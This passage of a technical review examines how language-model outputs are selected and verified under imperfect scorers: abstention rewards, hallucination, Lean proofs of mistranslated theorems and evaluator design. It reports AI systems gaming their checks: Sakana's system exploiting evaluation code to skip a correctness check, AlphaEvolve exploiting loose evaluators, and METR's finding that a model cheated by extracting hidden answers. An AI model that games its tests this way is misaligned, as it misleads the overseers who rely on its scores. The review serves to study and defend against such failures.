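The results were better on TriviaQA, an easier set of factual questions, where Qwen3-4B gave fewer wrong answers and more correct ones. Its scores on the AIME mathematics competition fell or stayed the same, while those of a second model, MiMo-7B, rose. The training also included unanswerable problems and long answers, so the 0.1 points for refusing are not the only possible cause of these changes. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found, across several models and datasets, that a moderate reward for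 abstaining can reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

### Does reinforcement learning make models hallucinate more?

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on three tests of truthfulness and concluded that reinforcement learning for reasoning increases hallucination, though their results include an exception. In the table, higher scores are better, and DeepSeek-R1 and o1 are the reasoning models.

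| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| o1 | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |

DeepSeek's reasoning model did worse than its ordinary model on every test, but OpenAI's did better. A full training pipeline can therefore produce a reasoning model that is no less truthful on these tests than the ordinary one. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two models in each pair may also differ in their data and other training stages.

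Some of the smaller reasoning models scored so low that a lack of truthfulness is unlikely to explain it. On HaluEval, where models choose which of two answers is correct, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6%, although random guessing would score 50%. It may often have failed to give a usable choice. This model had also learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, without reinforcement learning of its own.

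Li and Ng offer three theoretical reasons why rewarding only the final answer could cause hallucination:

- When correct answers are rare, most attempts give the model no information. If 1% of attempts are correct, the random variation in a single training update is about ten times its average size.
- To find correct answers at all, the model must keep producing varied ones, and many of these will be wrong.
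- If a model always gives the same wrong answer, it never earns a reward and receives no signal to change.

These arguments explain why training may leave errors in place, but they explain new errors less convincingly, because training never rewards a wrong final answer. But if a model makes a false claim on the way to a correct answer, the reward reinforces both. Li and Ng examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, and traced most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps.

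One remedy adds a reward for each sentence of the model's reasoning. A checking model compares the sentence with a reference text and gives 1 if the text supports it, −1 if the text contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. Training Qwen2.5-7B this way raised its TruthfulQA score from 38.2 to 58.4 and its HaluEval score from 48.0 to 83.0, and also improved its performance in mathematics. The method needs a suitable reference text for every question, and the checking model is another learned scorer that can be wrong.

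### When wrong answers earn a reward

In the calculations so far, wrong answers earned nothing. An imperfect verifier rewards some of them. If it accepts correct answers at a rate t and wrong ones at a rate f, an answer with probability p of being correct earns

f + (t − f)p

on average. As long as t is larger than f and both rates are the same for all answers, the generator that earns the most is still the one that is correct most often. Random errors of this kind make training slower, since they shrink the difference between correct and wrong answers from 1 to t − f, but they don't change its goal.

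The effect on abstention is worse. On a question with no correct answer, p is zero, but an answer still earns f, the false acceptance rate, on average. If the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers, guessing earns 0.2, twice the reward Wang and colleagues gave for a refusal. Training would then favour guessing on every question. A reward for refusing works only if it is larger than the false acceptance rate, so developers need to know that rate to set the reward. Wang and colleagues avoided most of this problem for short questions by requiring an exact match with a known answer.

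Real verifiers also accept some kinds of wrong answer far more often than others. Suppose a generator writes a correct answer 30% of the time, an ordinary wrong answer 69.9% of the time, and a particular empty phrase 0.1% of the time. The verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers, 5% of the ordinary wrong ones, and the empty phrase every time. In each round of training, the generator learns to write each kind of answer as often as it appears among the accepted ones.

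| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Empty phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% |
| 54 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% |

For the first ten rounds, the training looks like a complete success. The phrase then takes over because its acceptance rate is slightly higher, and each round multiplies that advantage. Best-of-N with a rare bad answer also looks successful before it fails, but there a developer can go back to a smaller N, whereas training has changed the generator.

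Tiwari and colleagues observed such a takeover when the small generator they trained ended up writing a single empty sentence. Dorner and colleagues' result about training gives the limiting case. If the ideal trained generator reproduces what sampling until acceptance would return, then its first attempt at a question with no correct answer is a wrong answer that passes the check.

Even an accurate scorer can distort training. For long answers, Wang and colleagues gave the main reward only if another model could verify every claim, which favors answers with fewer claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being correct, a 16-claim answer is entirely correct 44% of the time, and a 5-claim answer 77% of the time. The researchers added a penalty for uninformative answers, but Qwen3-4B still went from about 17 claims per answer to between 5 and 8 on FactScore, a test that uses biographies.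 The remaining claims were more often correct, but the answers left out details that readers may have wanted.

### Requests that cannot be met

An impossible programming request can look ordinary. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) includes 270 such requests. Some ask for something that theory rules out, such as using a fixed amount of memory to count exactly how many different items are in a stream. Others name a software package that doesn't exist. The paper also includes 91 similar requests that can be met, to identify models that refuse too often.

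The test covered 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with between 6.7 and 671 billion parameters. Each model gave one response per request, so no answer was selected from several candidates. Of the responses to impossible requests, 54% were ungrounded code, meaning code that relied on something nonexistent or claimed to do something impossible. Another 31% were refusals, and 15% were acceptable answers, such as code that corrected a misspelled package name. The ungrounded share ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B.

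Claude Opus 4.6 classified the responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. When the tested model used up its length limit on reasoning and returned an empty response, Claude often classified the response as a refusal, apparently because Claude's instructions included a note that the request was impossible. The researchers added a fixed rule for these cases.

Larger models were better at recognising theoretical impossibility than invented names. The table gives the share of responses with ungrounded code. The last column covers only JavaScript and Rust packages.

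| Model size | Theoretically impossible | Nonexistent packages and features | Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

This pattern fits the earlier distinction between a poor method and a missing fact. A model can deduce that an algorithm is impossible, but not whether someone has published a package under a plausible name. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, wrote code for all 22 nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. For one of them, it supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. The mistake is a security risk because an attacker can publish harmful code under a name that models often invent.

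In 19% of the ungrounded responses, the model warned that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, and then wrote the code anyway. This looks like the guessing that grading rewards. But 66% contained no warning, and in many of these cases the model may not have detected a problem. Models gave ungrounded responses to only 14% of requests with misspelled package names, but to 94% of requests with correctly spelled fictional JavaScript packages. A penalty for errors can't make a model abstain if nothing in the request lowers its confidence.

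The 17 models refused only one of 1,547 requests that could be met, so caution does not explain their few refusals. Wording also mattered, as models wrote ungrounded code for 64% of requests phrased as internal documentation, compared with 43% of those from someone who said they were learning the language.

Reasoning before answering did not reliably help. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, a reasoning model, gave ungrounded code 68% of the time, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an ordinary model of the same size. MiniMax-M3 also reasons, but on 28 of the 361 requests it reached its length limit without answering. With a limit eight times as long, it finished 23 of them.

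A search over several models would have trouble with 33 of the 270 requests, because each of them misled at least 16 of the 17 models. Checking package names against a registry would catch many of the invented packages. But in 43% of all ungrounded responses, the code could run and only the comments or explanation were wrong. This was also true of 18% of the responses about nonexistent packages and features. In those, the model had attached the fictional name to ordinary working code, so a registry lookup would have found nothing wrong.

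## Does an exact checker prevent the failure?

A search with a sound checker, such as the plan validators described earlier, could draw a million candidates without returning one that breaks the rules it was given. Proof assistants, which check mathematical proofs written in a formal language, work the same way. OpenAI used one called Lean for many of the results it published in 2026.

### What Lean checks

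A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem, and a proof. Lean turns the proof into a chain of elementary inferences, and a program called the kernel checks each one. If any inference fails, the kernel rejects the proof, however convincing it looks.

Every proof starts from axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Of the three standard axioms, one makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another picks an element from any nonempty collection, and the third treats equivalent objects as one object. Anyone can add more axioms, and if a new axiom contradicts the others, every statement becomes provable. Lean also has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing part of a proof.

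The reference manual for Lean describes four checks of increasing strictness.

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem, with no gap in the proof itself |
| List of axioms | Reveals gaps in earlier results that the proof uses, and any non-standard axioms |
| lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches theorems that bypassed it |
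| comparator | Builds the proof in a sealed-off environment and compares its statement with a trusted copy |

Even the strictest check relies on the logic being consistent, the kernel and comparator having no serious bugs, and the sealed-off environment staying secure. Lean's documentation for comparator describes an option to use a second, separately written kernel, so that a false proof would have to get past both. Some proofs depend on a calculation run in compiled code for speed. Such proofs rely on much more software, and the two strictest checks can't handle them.

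The manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. This is a sensible precaution even without any intent to deceive, because a search that tries enough candidates can find a bug in the checker by chance.

All four checks leave one question to people, which is whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

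### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

A perfect number equals the sum of its divisors, leaving out the number itself. For example, 6 is perfect because 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Whether every perfect number is even is one of the oldest problems in mathematics. Suppose a translator writes it in Lean like this:

```
theorem perfect_is_even (n : ℕ) (h₁ : 1 < n)
    (h₂ : ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d = n) : Even n
```

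In words, if n is a whole number above 1 and its divisors add up to n, then n is even. The mistake is that `divisors` includes n itself. Any n above 1 has at least the divisors 1 and n, which add up to n + 1, so the sum can never equal n and the two hypotheses contradict each other.

In logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover can derive that n is even in a few lines, and Lean will accept the proof. It would also accept a proof that n is odd. Both theorems are true because no number meets their conditions, but neither establishes anything about perfect numbers.

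The comparator tool would not help if the trusted copy contained the same mistake. Testing the statement with the number 6 would reveal it, because 6 should satisfy the second hypothesis, but its divisors in this version add up to 12. Replacing `divisors` with `properDivisors` corrects the statement and makes it as hard to prove as the original problem.

Besides having contradictory hypotheses, a statement can be wrong because it overlooks Lean's conventions. For example, Lean defines 1/0 as 0, and 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers. Overlooking these conventions can make a statement easy to prove, or false, for reasons unrelated to the intended mathematics.

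### Translating mathematics automatically

Writing formal statements and proofs by hand is slow, so developers increasingly have language models do it, which is called autoformalisation. Early models usually got it wrong. In 2022, Yuhuai Wu and colleagues reported that OpenAI's Codex perfectly translated 25.3% of the competition problems they examined into the language of another proof assistant, Isabelle. Models have improved greatly since then, so this figure is mainly of historical interest.

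Current models still mistranslate, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. In one example, a written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1 wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, the model produced a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which Lean accepted even though the written proof was wrong.

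The model's result is useful to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a student or journal editor might take the Lean check as evidence that the written argument was sound. Bastounis and colleagues therefore separate two tasks. In the first, the formal statement is already correct and the model has to find any proof that Lean accepts. The text is confirmed only if the model succeeds at the second task, which is to translate the whole text's definitions, intermediate results and arguments without changing their meaning.

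Their main case is OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The company published a paper claiming that solutions of these equations can break down in finite time, together with Lean code. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5. The Lean version is weaker because it assumes more to reach a similar conclusion. For another bound, the paper and the Lean code differ in both the formula and the argument. A mathematician could not cite the Lean code as support for reusing the paper's stronger results.

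None of this shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim it is. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem for every program. The theorem rules out a perfect translator for all texts, but it doesn't establish how often a good translator fails on ordinary ones.

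### Why a search favours mistranslated statements

A low rate of translation errors can still produce a high rate of misleading proofs. Errors like the one about perfect numbers turn a hard problem into an easy one, and a prover is more likely to solve easy problems.

Suppose a language model translates 1,000 problems, 950 of them correctly, and 30 of the 50 mistranslated statements have easy proofs. The table shows what a prover would return for three invented sets of problems.

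| Problems and prover | Correct statements proved | Mistranslated statements proved | Share of proofs with the wrong statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open problems, weak prover (solves 2%) | 19 | 30 | 61% |
| Open problems, strong prover (solves 20%) | 190 | 30 | 14% |
| Textbook exercises (solves 90%) | 855 | 30 | 3% |

In the first row, 95% of the statements express the intended theorem and Lean has checked every proof, yet most of the proofs are of the wrong theorem. This is the same selection effect that favours overrated answers in best-of-N. It is worst on the hardest problems, where a proof would be most valuable. An unexpectedly short proof of one of these problems is suspect.

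The effect grows if the system can translate each problem several times and stop once it proves any version. If each translation independently has a 3% chance of containing a mistake that makes the statement easy to prove, there is a 78% chance that at least one of 50 translations contains such a mistake. A developer can avoid this by settling the formal statement before the search starts and preventing the generator from changing it.

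### The 722 manuscripts

Lean has checked only some of the results in OpenAI's largest mathematical release. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, as reported in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model produced most of the material. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

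OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on a construction from the first. The company also revised 14 more, including by repairing proofs and correcting statements, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI as saying its own audit found them, whereas Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

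The three withdrawals out of 722 (0.4%) are not an estimate of the error rate, because hardly anyone had had time to read the manuscripts. Independent checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area of number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs.

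The way the results were selected adds to that worry. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Results without a formal proof must have passed some less exact check. If that check accepted, say, 2% of failed attempts, 3,500 failures would add 70 wrong papers to the collection.

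Two months earlier, OpenAI had been more cautious. It published ten results, all with Lean proofs, and took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Quartz (2026) noted that the code contained no "sorry" and took this to mean that Lean had fully verified every step. By the Lean manual's standards, the absence of "sorry" is a good start, but a proper check also involves listing the axioms and examining the statements.

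Formal proofs can take a lot of work to write. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs mathematics benchmarks, describes an 18-page paper that could cite a deep earlier result. The Lean version had to prove that result from first principles because Lean's library did not contain it. But formalisation can take less time than discovery. OpenAI reported that its model needed about 88 hours to develop the Navier–Stokes solution and 17 hours to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

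### When the evaluator is an ordinary program

Most searches outside mathematics rely on evaluators much looser than Lean. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that rewrites programs for graphics processors to make them faster. It used an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly modifies the best programs found so far. The company claimed the rewritten programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary versions.

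Outside programmers could not reproduce the speed-ups. The company then said in a correction, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

Scoring programs by speed especially rewards exploiting such a flaw. Suppose the original program takes 10 milliseconds and a good rewrite takes 5, making it twice as fast. A program that skips most of the work might take 0.1 milliseconds. If the correctness check misses this, the program appears to be 100 times faster than the original, a score no correct program can match. An evolutionary search makes the problem worse because it derives later programs from the winner, so they skip the same work.

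AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches in a similar way for mathematical constructions. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to many problems where the goal is an object with good numerical properties, such as one that satisfies an inequality with a better constant. In some cases, the system exploited a loose evaluator, which the researchers then had to tighten.

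An invented problem shows how an evaluator can be loose even when all its calculations are correct. The task is to find a function f on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never negative and has the lowest possible average. That average is 0, but the evaluator only checks that f is not negative at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −100 sin²(10πx) is 0 at all eleven points and negative everywhere between them, so it passes with an average of −50. Replacing 100 with a larger number lowers the average further.

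Adding more points would catch this function, but another bad function could still pass the check at the new points. A better evaluator also calculates L, an upper limit on how steep the function is. With points h apart, f can fall by at most Lh/2 from its value at the nearest checked point. If f is at least Lh/2 at every checked point, it can't be negative anywhere. The bad function has a maximum steepness of about 3,140, so the evaluator rejects it for not reaching about 157 at every checked point.

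The new test is sound, but it rejects some valid functions. For example, it rejects x², which is never negative. The steepness of x² reaches 2, so the test requires a value of at least 0.1 at every point, and x² is 0 at the first point. Placing the points closer together reduces these false rejections but takes more computation. With points 0.001 apart, x² + 0.001 passes.

Developers can also look for exploits after the search. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examines thousands of attempts by coding agents to optimise programs, and compares their scores with results on realistic tasks set aside for this comparison. A program that improves its score but not its results on these tasks has probably exploited the evaluator.

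### Tests that reject correct programs

An evaluator can also be too strict. SWE-bench Verified, the set of software issues on which Iyengar tested a coding agent, uses hidden tests to decide whether a patch fixes an issue. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose these because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one.

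They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or 82 of the 138:

| Fault | Share of audited problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation and reject other correct ones | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests loaded a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the description. A correct patch failed immediately if it used a different name for the function or had no such function. In another problem, the description covered one bug but the tests covered three.

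Because OpenAI picked problems that a model had struggled with, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

Some models passed such problems, apparently because they remembered the original fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model mentioned the parameter in its reasoning, along with roughly which software version had introduced it. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts. Models that have seen the answers can therefore pass overly strict tests that good programmers who haven't seen them would fail. A developer who used the benchmark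 to choose between models would partly be selecting the ones that had memorized more answers.

Careful review had not prevented these faults. When OpenAI created the set in 2024, three experts independently examined each of 1,699 candidate problems, and they kept only 500. After the audit, the company recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later also found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

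### How should a cheating run count?

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had the opposite problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model often got a good result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calls this cheating, and detected it more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

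The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these runs.

| Cheating runs count as | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing, because METR discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | |

A small example shows why the differences are so large. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly in two, fails in three and cheats in five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if METR discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last rate is above 50%, so changing the scoring rule can move the estimated horizon from well below the length of these tasks to well above it.

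A run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly, so none of the three rules measures what METR wants to know. Counting these runs as failures may underrate the model, counting them as successes may overrate it, and discarding them left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the figures robust. Based on other benchmarks and the general trend, it believes the model's abilities are not far beyond those of its strongest competitors.

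The test programs could not settle this alone, because they did not check whether a task was solved by legitimate means. NIST, the US standards institute, tells evaluators that a scoring function must capture their intent and resist gaming. METR's case shows that these two requirements are connected, because evaluators who leave part of their intent out of the tests create an opportunity for gaming.

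### What moves into the specification

A sound checker prevents the failure if the specification is right. Every answer the system returns is then correct, whatever the search budget, although the search may find nothing.

An exact checker doesn't protect against a mistake in its specification, and sampling again doesn't help because the mistake affects every candidate in the same way. A noisy verifier, by contrast, may reject one wrong answer after accepting another. A thousand proofs of the faulty statement about perfect numbers would all pass, and a second kernel would accept them too. The usual measurements don't reveal the error either, because accuracy according to the checker is 100%.

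An exact checker helps mainly by leaving people less to inspect. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has a 1,147-page proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics, and that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. A faithful Lean version of such a proof would let reviewers concentrate on the final statement and the definitions behind it. They could try known examples, as with the number 6, and confirm that the hypotheses don't contradict each other. They would still have to read the argument to understand it or reuse its intermediate results.

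How much this saves depends on how short the specification is compared with the answer. Many famous theorems can be stated in one line. A complete specification for a software patch might be longer than the patch, since it would have to cover every feature that the patch must not break. A timetable and a list of opening hours can rule out invented trains and visits to closed museums in a travel plan, but they can't rule out a dull day. Developers still need human judgement or a learned scorer where nobody can write down exactly what they want.

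## What makes selection under an imperfect scorer safer, and by how much?

When nobody can write an exact specification, the system has to choose answers using a scorer that makes mistakes. Even without correcting those mistakes, developers can limit the damage by changing how the system uses the scores.

### Drawing at random from the top

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser as an alternative to systems that always pick the highest-scoring option. A quantiliser ranks the candidates by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. With 1,000 candidates and q set to 10%, it returns any of the top 100 with equal probability.

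This makes each answer at most 1/q times as likely as in a single draw, so the expected harm from bad answers is also at most 1/q times as large, however badly the scorer overrates them. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which a generator writes a correct answer 30% of the time, an ordinary wrong one 69.9%, and a bad answer with the highest score 0.1%.

| Method | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Bad answer |
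|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Best of 1,000 | 37% | 0% | 63% |
| Quantiliser, q = 10% | 99% | 0% | 1% |

Drawing more candidates doesn't raise the quantiliser's 1%. But the method wastes good candidates when correct answers are rare. If the generator were correct only 1% of the time, most of the top tenth would be wrong, and the quantiliser would return a correct answer about 10% of the time, compared with 57% for best-of-100. The guarantee also offers little protection if the generator often writes harmful answers, because it only limits the risk to ten times the generator's own.

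### Limiting the reward for an extreme score

InferenceTimePessimism, which Huang and colleagues propose, also limits how much more likely an answer can become, but it still favours higher scores. A setting β controls how cautious it is. The method has three steps:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over these answers is exactly 1. This quantity is an answer's weight, meaning how many times as likely the method makes it as a single draw does.
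3. Go through a batch of answers in order, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight. Return the first one accepted, or an extra draw if none is.

Answers that score below λ get zero weight. Above λ, the weight rises linearly with the score, so an extreme score brings only a moderate advantage.

In the same example, suppose the bad answer scores 1, correct answers 0.9 and ordinary wrong answers 0.5. If β is 0.1, λ comes out at about 0.57. A correct answer then has a weight of 3.3 and the bad answer 4.3. With many candidates, different values of β give these results:

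| β | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 61% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | 98.7% | 0% | 1.3% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 0% | 10% |

A large β hardly improves on a single draw, and a very small one brings back the problem of best-of-N. With a well-chosen β, the method's shortfall matches the lower bound described earlier, up to a constant factor. For any fixed β, the guarantee still holds as N grows. But the best β depends on the scorer's average error and on how hard it is to get good answers from the generator, and developers usually know neither.

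Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, using Phi-3-Mini, a small 2024 model, to generate answers. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
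| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

InferenceTimePessimism avoided the loss with the weakest reward model but did about as well as a single answer, and it brought no benefit with the two largest. Many of the differences on MATH and the MMLU exam questions were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers chose the best β for it but kept best-of-N at 8,192 candidates. Sriraman and Block observe that best-of-N with a well-chosen N was mostly either more accurate than InferenceTimePessimism in these experiments or needed fewer samples.

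Sriraman and Block offer a simpler alternative that penalises selection only when it makes an answer more than M times as likely as in a single draw. A quantiliser with q = 1/M never exceeds this limit. They prove that, with suitable tuning, their method's win rate is optimal and does not fall as N grows, whereas InferenceTimePessimism can have an arbitrarily worse win rate.

### How greedy should the selection be?

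All these methods have a setting that someone must choose. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the setting where average true quality peaks. It needs a sample of answers for which both the scorer's ratings and the true quality are known. It works with best-of-N and with soft best-of-N, which picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), where λ now sets how greedy the selection is.

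They also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number n from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and runs best-of-N with n + 1 candidates. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this almost exactly reproduces the best possible trade-off between a high score and a small KL divergence, with an excess divergence of at most 0.007. Developers can also make finer adjustments than in best-of-N, because μ doesn't have to be a whole number. But Best-of-Poisson doesn't detect overrated answers. With μ at 9, it would return the bad answer in the example about 1% of the time, the same as best-of-10.

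HedgeTune relies on a theorem that, as selection gets greedier, true quality either moves in one direction or reverses direction exactly once. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too general. Suppose answers are ranked by score, and the bottom half are wrong, those from the 50th to the 99th percentile are correct, those from the 99th to the 99.99th are wrong, and the rest are correct. Best-of-N is then right 49% of the time with one candidate, 90% with 10, about 6% with 500 and 99% with 50,000. Gui and colleagues prove a more careful version, in which the accuracy of best-of-N can reverse direction no more often than the share of correct answers does along the ranking. A single peak is a reasonable assumption for many scorers, but a developer has to check it.

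A single level of greediness may also be wrong for some questions. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts it for each question using only the scores of that question's answers. It rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and models the share of answers within u of the maximum as u^(1/κ). If κ is 0.5, only 1% of answers score above 0.9, and if κ is 2, 32% do. The method estimates κ from the highest scores. When κ is small, it favours high scores almost as strongly as soft best-of-N does, and when κ is large, it moves towards the straight-line weights of InferenceTimePessimism.

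Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, although here the term means that many answers score near the maximum, not that a few score far above the rest. They report that their method gets better results than fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, with a range of generators and reward models. It needs no labelled answers, which is a practical advantage, but it can't determine from scores alone whether the top answers are correct. It would treat two scorers with identical spreads of scores alike, even if one ranked correct answers highest and the other ranked fabricated ones highest.

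### Marking down unfamiliar answers

A reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) estimate how unfamiliar each candidate answer is and lower its score accordingly.

The estimate uses the reward model's features, the numbers it computes internally before producing a score. Before the search, the developer trains a second, smaller network to predict these features on ordinary answers from the generator. This requires practice problems but no labels of right and wrong. The predictions are accurate for answers like those in training and usually worse for unusual ones. During the search, the system subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from each candidate's score and returns the candidate with the highest result. This adds about as much computation per candidate as the reward model needs.

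The test used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and OASST as the reward model. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K, so the other two problem sets were outside its training data.

| Accuracy | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, best N | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Reward model, 512 candidates | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty, 512 candidates | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
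| Penalty alone, 512 candidates | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and made accuracy slightly higher than the reward model alone achieved at any N. In the last row, the system ignored the reward model's score and returned the most familiar-looking answer. This did almost as well as the penalty on GSM8K and better on the other two sets. Much of the benefit therefore came from preferring familiar-looking answers, and using this reward model's scores lowered accuracy outside GSM8K. Accuracy on those two sets was so low that the results are weak evidence about how the method would work with a competent scorer.

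In a separate comparison on GSM8K, Yu and colleagues found that accuracy depended on which features they used to train the predictor. With the same strong penalty and 512 candidates, accuracy was 81.0% with the reward model's own features and 74.9% with those of a random network.

A penalty on unfamiliar answers can reject a proof that is original but correct. It can also miss mistakes that look familiar. For example, an invented train in an ordinary-looking itinerary might get hardly any penalty. The feasibility evaluators described earlier address this more directly because they estimate whether the agent can reach a target rather than whether the target looks typical.

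Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models is another sign that an answer is unfamiliar. Developers train several models that differ, for example, in their random starting values, and compare the scores. If three models give one answer 9, 9 and 3 and another 7, 7 and 7, both average 7, but a cautious system that uses the lowest score picks the second. In experiments modelled on those of Gao and colleagues, Thomas Coste and others found in 2023 that such conservative scoring nearly eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-N. Scoring takes more compute with each added model.

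Ensembles can't help when all the models overrate the same answer, because there is no disagreement to detect. Suppose each model's scoring error has a variance of 1, half of it shared by all the models and half independent. Averaging five models lowers the variance to 0.6, but adding more models can't bring it below 0.5. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that models with separate pretraining made better ensembles than models that differed only in their final training, but over-optimisation persisted where every member had the same bias.

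### Planning from a labelled pilot

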